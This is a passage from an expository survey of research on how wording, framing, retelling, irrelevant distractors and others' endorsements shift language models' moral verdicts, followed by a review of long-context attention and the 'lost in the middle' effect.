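As Huang's formula implies, these biases mattered most in near-ties. Sonnet 4.5's answers to the paired questions agreed on dilemmas where it strongly favored one option, but differed widely where it was nearly balanced.

Huang measured how balanced a model was between the two courses of action without relying on yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, under 24 combinations of wording, scale and direction. A model's stance, from −1 to +1, was the difference between its average ratings of the two courses. Ratings also depend on the form of the question, but their spread across forms was only 0.10 to 0.21.

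A small average bias can therefore have very different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the wording had almost no effect on its answers, which is fairly good evidence that it resists wording effects. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three. Huang's analysis suggests that it had substantial biases toward "no" and toward the first option, but that these partly cancelled each other and had few chances to affect its answers.

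Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the test could hardly measure its susceptibility. In Huang's formula, the parameter s describes how gradually a model moves from one verdict to the other, and for this model it was only 0.03. At that value, a pull of 0.1 would change endorsement from 99% in one form to 16% in the other on a dilemma with a stance of 0.05. On a dilemma with a stance of 0.3, endorsement would stay above 99% in both forms.

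Huang tested the formula by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new dilemmas, all of them near-ties. Huang finalized the predictions before looking at any of the yes/no answers.

| | Predicted pull | Observed pull |
|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close to the actual ones, although the old average would have predicted the effect of position even better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. The formula can therefore roughly estimate how biased a set of verdicts will be, but it can't reliably identify the verdicts that the wording has changed.

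### "Yes or No" and "No or Yes" in the trolley problem

The trolley problem shows that the effect of order is hard to see when a model strongly favors one answer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models whether to pull the lever that diverts the trolley. The original prompt asked for a "Yes or No" answer, and a second version asked for "No or Yes". A third kept the original order but replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it is morally permissible. The table gives the share of "Yes" answers among 100 runs of each version.

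| Model | "Yes or No" | "No or Yes" | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

Only GPT-4o mini clearly responded to the swap, but it also kept answering "Yes" to pulling the lever in a version that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its unanimous "Yes" is therefore weak evidence of what it would approve.

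Order had a larger effect when the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge, where it changed how often the models refused to answer. When "Yes or No" became "No or Yes", o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% and its "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%. In o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. Both models said "Yes" in at most 6% of runs under either order. A researcher who discarded the refusals would therefore see little change in the verdicts and miss the large increase in how often the models gave one.

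Refusals also account for much of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99%. In 69% of the original runs, it refused or gave no clear answer, apparently because "Should I…?" sounds like a request for advice on a real emergency. An act can be permissible without being what one should do, though Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent. The difference matters for GPT-4o mini, which said "Yes" to pushing the man in 7% of runs when asked whether the user should do it, and in 92% when asked whether doing so is permissible. Those answers can be consistent, although it is surprising for a judge to permit the push so often and almost never recommend it.

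GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. With the same model version and prompt, it answered "Yes" to the original lever question in 30% of runs on March 5 and 14% on March 14. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. If so, part of what looks like a model's moral judgment may come from the software around it.

### "He should not rob the store"

Negation is a severe test because it reverses a sentence's meaning while changing few of its words. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts contained the statement that he should rob the store, and others the statement that he should not.

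Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the act. By this measure, four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters supported the proposed acts 24% of the time when the prompt said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". With the same change, support rose from 25% to 34% in eight American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fell from 37% to 21% in four Chinese ones. Elkins and Chun also report a 76-point swing in the small models, but those prompts also changed the goal and added a condition, so negation alone can't account for it.

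The small models mostly disagreed with both statements, much as a model might answer "no" to both versions of a yes/no question. The American models look nearly consistent on average, but they made large errors in individual cases. In the robbery dilemma, their apparent support for the crime jumped from 40% to 98% when the statement said the man should not commit it.

A closer reading suggests that many of the reversals were not changes of moral view. Two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave. Of the 102 that the simple count had classed as support, 39 did not support the act, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed it. A model might "disagree" that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. The prompts made the models commit to a decision before giving their reasons.

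Averaged over the 16 models, the simple count puts support for the act at about 28% in the "should" form and 42% in the "should not" form. The estimates based on human readers instead fall from 34% to 26%. Those two percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they show that relying on one-word answers can get even the direction of a rewording's effect on a model's judgment wrong. They also still show an inconsistency, since a consistent judge would support the act equally often in both forms.

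### Does reasoning remove the bias?

Reasoning reduced the largest biases in Huang's study. When the models could reason before answering, yes-no bias shrank by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. Elkins and Chun found a similar effect in Grok 4.1. Its apparent support for an act varied by up to 47 points between phrasings without reasoning and by 20 with it.

Other models improved only partly or got worse. Maximum reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but left its response to the wording about the same. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-no bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's bias toward affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that its yes-no bias didn't reflect, since it stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

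Models don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of calls, and Luna produced none in 60%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, it typically used seven tokens. The models may have reasoned so little because the question called for a one-word answer. If so, asking for a one-word moral verdict could make the verdict less reliable by discouraging reasoning.

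### Answers in the model's own words

Huang also removed the answer options ("yes", "no" or letters) and had the model state in its own words what it would do. Two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, then recorded which course the first model had chosen in each statement. They could also record that it had made no clear choice.

Although the chatbots were free to hedge, both readers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. The readers' few disagreements were all about whether the model had made a choice, not which choice it had made. Reversing the order of the options for the readers didn't reverse any recorded verdicts.

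The free-text verdicts also agreed fairly well with the numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. They matched the yes/no answers equally well once Huang averaged those over the opposite forms of the question. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results are good evidence that the models had fairly stable leanings even though their one-word answers were inconsistent. But with a correlation of 0.87, the methods could still give different verdicts on near-tie cases, and agreement between them can't show that a leaning is morally right.

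The method can also distinguish a biased answer from an unusual opinion. In a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99 in favor of sacrificing some people for the greater good, while the other models averaged about −0.67. Its reasoning also supported the sacrifice, its ratings matched when Huang reversed the scale, and it chose the same course in free text, which shows that it disagreed with the other models about the case rather than misreading the scale.

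Free text works less well when a model has no settled verdict to report. Huang checked 120 of the hardest answers by hand and almost always agreed with the two automated readers about which course a model had chosen. He agreed less often about whether it had chosen at all, matching the Claude reader 88% of the time and the GPT reader 78%. Elkins and Chun had more trouble when they tried to replace their human readers with GPT-4o mini. It identified support and opposition well but never classed an answer as uncertain or as a refusal, although the human readers had done so for 23 of the 198 answers. An automated reader like this would record a verdict even when a model is undecided, which is the same fault that made the yes/no questions unreliable.

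## Does a model judge the same case differently when it is retold?

A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can tell the story in the first or third person, mention that their friends agree with them, or begin with the weather. These choices don't change what happened, although they may change what a reader can infer. Wording sways people too, including philosophers answering the save/die problem.

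*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how often a model's verdict changes when a case is retold. It uses 2,939 posts about everyday conflicts, collected from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues had used. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models judged each original three times and each rewritten version once, which gave 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. A verdict on a rewritten post counts as flipped if it differs from the same model's most common verdict on the original.

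Small edits removed a background sentence, changed a detail such as the time of day, or added a remark about, for example, the weather. Persuasive edits added a sentence about the narrator's guilt or innocence, other people's opinions, or someone's past behaviour. Two other rewrites reframed the whole post.

| Model | Small edits | Persuasive edits | Reframed posts | Three readings of the original disagreed |
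|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the flips after small edits as noise, because the 7.5% flip rate is close to the models' variation between repeats. This interpretation is slightly too favorable to the models. The last column counts every post on which three readings did not all agree, whereas a flip requires one new verdict to differ from the majority of three. On a post with two plausible verdicts, chance produces such a flip only one-third to two-thirds as often as it produces disagreement among three readings. Chance should therefore flip less than 3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but small edits flipped 7.3%.

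Reframing had a much larger effect. In one post, the narrator says that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" and later told them to keep it. In the third-person version, "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" and later told them to keep it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. Everyone behaves the same way in both versions, but in the second the ex is a "partner", the casual spelling is gone, and the story is no longer told by one side of the quarrel.

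### How much of the effect came from the narrator?

The 24.3% is an average of two rewrites. Telling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other rewrite kept the posts' first-person narration and flipped 21.3%. It removed the references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", changing the answer labels to match. These are different questions, since someone can be at fault for a broken vase without being an asshole. Because so many verdicts changed even when the story stayed in the first person, the switch to the third person may explain only a small part of the 27.3%.

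Changing only the way the models were asked also changed some verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate text that the model reads before the user's message, changed 22.5% of verdicts overall, including 39% of GPT-4.1's but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

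In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, models gave the same verdict across three ways of asking in only 35.7% of model-case pairs. That figure appears to include a free-form condition, in which the model received the post without instructions and another model classified its reply. Across the three prompts that asked for a verdict, the models were consistent on 59% to 68% of the posts. The classifier agreed with one human reader on only 48% of a sample of replies and with another on 56%, so some of the apparent changes in verdict are probably classification errors. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9% in the free-form condition, where the models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice.

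Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects a model's verdict more than how the story is told. But their comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1,200 posts contained equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the hardest to flip. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most easily. The 1,200 posts therefore included a larger share of easily flipped verdicts than the full collection did.

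A verdict was roughly twice as likely to flip on posts where a model's answers varied a lot between repeats as on posts where they hardly varied. Of the flips caused by rewriting, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency across the three structured prompts only slightly, from 67.8% to 69.2%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 61.3% consistent, compared with 58.6% for V3.

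### When a retelling changes the evidence

A model that changes its verdict when a case is retold has made a mistake only if both versions support the same conclusions about what happened. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, and a sensible reader allows for that. An impersonal account suggests that the writer has no stake in the outcome. A model that judges the two versions differently may just be accounting for how reliable each one seems.

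To keep the moral facts fixed, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told Gemini not to change the activities, settings or relationships when it reframed a post. Two people then checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds. Both found the central conflict intact in every post, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful change of viewpoint can affect how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem to each other.

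Across the two reframings, 1,852 flips turned an acquittal of the narrator into blame and 1,254 did the reverse. This might mean that the models side with whoever is speaking to them. If they distrusted people who tell their own story, an impersonal retelling should have helped the narrator. But most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, so random flips would also have produced more blame. The count also includes flips from the rewrite that kept the first person.

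Whether a model should change its verdict when a case is retold may also depend on the question. In another post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, since caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". The new sentence shows that he has no doubts about what he did, but it doesn't change what happened. His lack of doubt could count slightly against him if the question is whether he is an asshole, but not if it is whether he was wrong to speak up.

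Researchers could separate evidence from framing by showing a model both versions of a case together and asking whether any difference between them matters morally. If the model answered no but gave the versions opposite verdicts in separate conversations, the verdicts would be inconsistent with its answer. Researchers wouldn't have to decide for themselves which details are relevant.

### Picnics and bad smells

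Another approach is to keep the case the same and put something unrelated before it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on experiments in which people became more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The researchers chose 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One story might describe a picnic and another a foul smell.

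The stories contained no moral lessons and no very upsetting events, such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse someone from an ordinary duty. When a story came directly before a dilemma, the word "Later" separated the two. When the model judged somebody else's behaviour, the story went into the system prompt, away from the description of that behaviour.

On ambiguous dilemmas, the stories shifted the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. They also shifted choices in clear-cut cases. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B was 30 points less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule than with no story. But in every model the difference between an unpleasant and a neutral story was at most about 9 points, so most of Llama's shift came from adding any text at all.

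When Gemma 3 4B judged everyday behaviour, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one. On longer posts from the Reddit forum, the stories still changed verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

Three of the four models in the main experiments had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in the small Gemma and Llama models. Qwen3-4B's reasoning text suggests one possible cause, which is that the model was predicting what a person in a certain mood would do instead of deciding what to do. After a prompt about a messy roommate, the text included speculation about whether the user was in a bad mood and how that could influence the user's decision.

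### Does it matter what other people think?

Some edits give the model someone's opinion of the case but no reason for it. Among van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive edits, a line saying that other people thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect. It raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. The shift could be reasonable, because friends may know things that the post leaves out, but a good judge would still have to tell reliable opinions from misleading ones.

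Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models questions with two possible answers and then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. This endorsement came without reasons, so a model could judge it only by what it already knew or believed. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection with an answer key, and the factual ones from two other collections.

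| Effect of a strongly worded endorsement | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected when it favoured the right one | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers abandoned when it favoured the wrong one | 31.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly filter endorsements on factual questions but not on moral ones. Chance-level agreement with the moral answer key is a simpler explanation. Before any endorsement, the models agreed with the key only 50.3% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, and GPT-4o scored 48.6%. If a model's answers have no connection with the key, endorsements that agree with the key and ones that contradict it will affect the model about equally, however well it reasons. Scores this low across nine models also raise doubts about the questions or the key.

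The experiment is better evidence of how easily some models change their answers to match an endorsement. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its "right" moral answers and GPT-4o mini 68%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased compliance with both helpful and misleading endorsements. An instruction to judge independently of other people's views reduced compliance with both by nearly the same amount, so it made the models less likely to change their answers but no better at telling helpful endorsements from misleading ones.

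### Changes that perhaps should matter

A moral judge should respond to some changes in a story, so Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes that they consider morally relevant and that are known to shift people's judgments. In one scenario, killing the leader of a gang is the only way to save its hostages. A variation can spell out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the decision-maker's family.

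GPT-4o wrote variations of 302 scenarios, with instructions to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same. The researchers reviewed the variations by hand. Each of 22 models then answered every version 60 times in separate sessions. To reduce bias from the answer format, the researchers used three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually kept to the rules shifted about as far as undecided ones. A survey of 132 people, using 20 of the scenarios, found shifts of similar size. Involving the family moved people most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3, whereas explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

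That difference matters because some of the three changes give a better reason than others to judge the case differently. Many people think that we owe more to our families than to strangers, so a judge may have a good reason to treat a case about relatives differently from one about strangers. Spelling out a benefit that the reader could already infer adds no such reason, so the change that shifted most models' judgments furthest also looks the most like a framing effect.

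Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios didn't always respond to the changes as people did. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the survey respondents on 45% of the originals, but its responses to vivid suffering were almost unrelated to people's. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, agreed on only 35% but followed people's shifts fairly closely. With only 20 scenarios, these comparisons are rough, but they are a reason to be careful about calling a model humanlike after testing it on one version of each case.

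### Changing the prompt around an unchanged dilemma

The interpretive problem nearly disappears when the story stays the same word for word. Oh and Demberg used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. They changed only the labels, the order, and the text around the two outcomes. For example, some prompts used different separators between sections, and one turned "Respond with one word only" into a question. Each dilemma had 16 versions.

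Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model in this comparison, changed an average of 16% of its answers when the prompt kept the original "Case" labels and 25% when the prompt used letters instead. It gave the same answer in all 16 versions on 12.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 1.3% for Llama 3 8B and none for Llama 2 7B.

Oh and Demberg infer that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. They first ruled out a failure to follow instructions, because the models answered accurately across the different prompts when one option killed people and the other spared them.

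Their conclusion still seems too strong for the largest model. If its changes had been spread randomly across the dilemmas, fewer than 3% of dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout. More did, so some of its verdicts were much firmer than others. It was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans rather than pets. It changed its answer more often on choices where a good judge might have no preference, such as whether to save the fitter person. Some of the changes were probably also due to chance.

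These experiments also exposed a flaw in an earlier study that had reported moral preferences in several models. Its scenarios had not distributed features such as age and species evenly between the two cases. A model that nearly always picked "Case 1" could therefore seem to be choosing based on whichever features were more common there. With balanced scenarios, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

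### Are current models more consistent?

Most of the models in these moral experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. More recent evidence comes from outside ethics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants.

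The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a set correctly across repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some drop is inevitable, because more attempts give a model more chances to fail. But all five succeeded on every set when they needed only one success in several tries, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so consistently.

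These results make it risky to assume that a model that handles one version of a moral case well will handle the next version the same way, but they don't measure moral judgment. The exam questions have correct answers, and 73% of the errors came from misreading images, which written dilemmas don't contain. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

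## What does a long text do to a model's attention?

Most of the moral cases in the experiments so far fit on a page or two, but real decisions often involve much more text. The sixty-page hospital file with one sentence about the patient's refusal would be roughly 40,000 to 50,000 tokens, and an insurer might want a model to consider two hundred past decisions at once. The largest current models accept about a million tokens. How well they use that text depends on where the relevant facts are, how many there are and what other text resembles them.

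### How attention divides its weight

At every layer, a step called attention brings information from elsewhere in the text into a token's list of numbers. To update one token, the model scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those tokens contain. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

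Because the weights add up to one, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose for simplicity that a single token carries the patient's refusal and scores 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same. Since exp(5) is about 148, this token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. Among 100 tokens, it gets 148/(148 + 99), or about 60% of the total weight. In a longer text, the same 5-point lead gives it a much smaller share.

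| Tokens in the text | Weight of a token that leads by 5 | Lead needed to keep 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 14.2 |

Dilution need not stop a model from attending to the refusal. As the last column shows, each tenfold increase in length raises the necessary lead by only about 2.3 points, and training can teach a model to produce larger leads. Each layer also has several attention "heads" with separate scores, so one head can respond to refusals while another tracks grammar. A model that reasons before answering can copy the refusal into its working text, much closer to the verdict.

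Training texts matter too. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes weak performance to training that did not show models that a crucial fact can be anywhere in a text. In the paper, training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short passages anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced the loss of information from the middle.

Similar passages are harder for a model to handle than filler. If eight other sentences score as high as the refusal, each of the nine gets at most a ninth of that head's weight, however short the text is.

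### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that position matters comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Models did best when that passage came at the very beginning or end and worst when it was near the middle.

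GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it was given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it was given no passages. When it was given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with no passages at all. These texts contained at most about 3,000 tokens of Wikipedia, so a text doesn't have to be very long to cause the problem. Versions of the same models that accepted longer texts were no better at using them.

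Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could look up an entry in a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes, which requires no understanding of language. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models again did worst when the entry was in the middle. Putting the question before the list as well as after it almost eliminated these errors, though it made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

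*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found a different curve. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and in long inputs they often used facts from the middle better than facts from the start.

### Is the U-shape built into the architecture?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before a model has learned anything. In an untrained model the relevance scores are nearly equal, so each token takes a plain average of itself and everything before it. With a single layer, every token would influence the last one equally. With two layers, the first token also influences the last one through the second token, the third and so on, while a late token has few such routes. For a model with H layers that did nothing but average, the influence of a token at position x, measured as a fraction of the text, would be

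ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has 4.6 times the average influence, one halfway through has 0.7 times, and one at 95% has 0.05 times. This explains the advantage of the beginning. The end has an advantage because residual connections add each layer's result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the last token's own content can reach the output directly. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

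Chowdhury found the predicted curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The trained model's curve had the same overall shape but also had sharp peaks of influence where one document ended and another began, which suggests that training taught the model to respond to those boundaries. Removing the method of encoding word positions, which many engineers had blamed for the weak influence of text in the middle, left the untrained model's curve almost unchanged.

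Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar account in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and also derived broad, often U-shaped patterns. They do give position encoding a role, but this is compatible with Chowdhury's result because the encoding's effect could emerge during training.

These results explain where the bias starts, but they don't show that it must remain. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token could influence the output, not how accurately a model uses it, and says the bias may be possible to overcome. The trained model also had only half a billion parameters. Some models now reliably find facts in the middle of a text, which they couldn't do if the architecture made the middle unusable.

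### Finding one passage is nearly solved

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on a test in which the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing".

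That is fair for the task of finding a passage, at least in the strongest models. Others still have trouble at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of answers. At lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle. On a separate set of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% with texts of around 20,000. The longer texts had different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that can only answer "permissible" or "wrong" can evidently have trouble reading a long case.

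GraphWalks tests whether a model can also follow connections. It fills the context with links between randomly named points. One task is to find every point that links directly to a given point, and the other is to find every point exactly a certain number of steps away from it. The scores Anthropic published in June 2026 penalize both missed points and wrong ones.

| Model | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million | Several steps, 256,000 tokens | Several steps, 1 million |
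|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5's score fell only a little when it just had to find direct links, but by about 12 points when it had to follow several steps. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) replaces GraphWalks with a programming test in which the model rebuilds existing software, sometimes using the full million tokens. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the checks, but the card doesn't break this result down by length, so we can't tell how much a longer text lowers the score.

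### Combining many facts is still hard

One small model was much better at finding a fact in a long text than at combining several. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks at several lengths, with 30 trials each. The model always found a fact at a fixed position, even in 28,000 tokens, and at that length it still identified the most common words with 90% accuracy. But its accuracy at following a value through six steps of reassignment had dropped to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. The length of text the model can handle therefore depends on the task.

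Stronger models fail on harder versions of the same kind of task. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of random letter strings and asked them to find five neighbouring "words" in alphabetical order. Each list was about 128,000 tokens long, and some included eight planted near-misses, runs of five words with two in the wrong order. All three models in the table used high reasoning effort.

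| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run among scattered near-misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run when the near-misses are next to it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The texts were equally long in all four rows, so length alone can't explain the collapse in the third. The models could distinguish the real run from the near-misses when they were close together, but not when they were scattered over the whole list. Finding the longest run, unlike finding a run of a stated length, also requires a model to keep track of the best candidate so far.

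These failures look less like a fixed limit of attention for two reasons. First, models most often failed because they used up their allowance of 16,000 output tokens before finishing. With eight times the allowance, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%, although it fell to 10% when the words were shorter and more than twice as many of them fit into the same number of tokens. Second, scattering the near-misses lowered scores much less in lists taken from real documents. Opus 4.6's score fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%.

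Models seem to have more trouble extracting information from a long text than drawing the final inference from it. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models had to answer questions that depended on many records. Working directly from the full text, they got 28.7% right in one comparison and 43.1% in another. Asking them to reason step by step raised the first figure slightly but lowered the second. On a larger set of such tasks, a Qwen model scored 93% when it was given exact totals instead of extracting them itself.

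*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that the strongest models score close to the maximum on RULER, a standard long-context test, but not on OOLONG, which joins many small classification tasks into one document and tests models on the totals.

### A case told over several turns

Models can also lose information in a short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi, and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user reveals ordinary tasks one piece at a time. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

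The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 90% when they got a whole task at once and 65% when they got it in pieces over several turns. When the same pieces came together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the task had lost little information. Two turns were enough to cause the drop in the two models tested for this. The models could still do the tasks on a good run, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points.

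Laban and Hayashi trace the loss partly to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on those answers. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, which resembles the lost middle. In a further experiment on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got all the pieces in one message, 59.1% when it got them one by one, and 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end of the piecemeal conversation. That final message contained every fact the model needed, so the earlier turns must have lowered its score.

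People who ask for advice about a quarrel rarely tell the whole story at once. A woman might write first that her brother has stopped speaking to her, then that she sold their mother's ring, and only after the model's second reply that their mother had asked her to sell it. If the model condemned the sale in that reply, its verdict is part of the text it reads when it considers the new fact.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. This is consistent with the good runs. Training can evidently close much of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models on piecemeal conversations to imitate the answers they gave when they saw everything at once. These models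 reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. According to the paper, even frontier models still had the gap in May 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at taking in new requirements as a task develops, but gives no score for this.

### From word lists to moral cases

None of these experiments required a model to compare moral cases, principles or precedents across a long text. Applying their results to moral judgment is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on the task.

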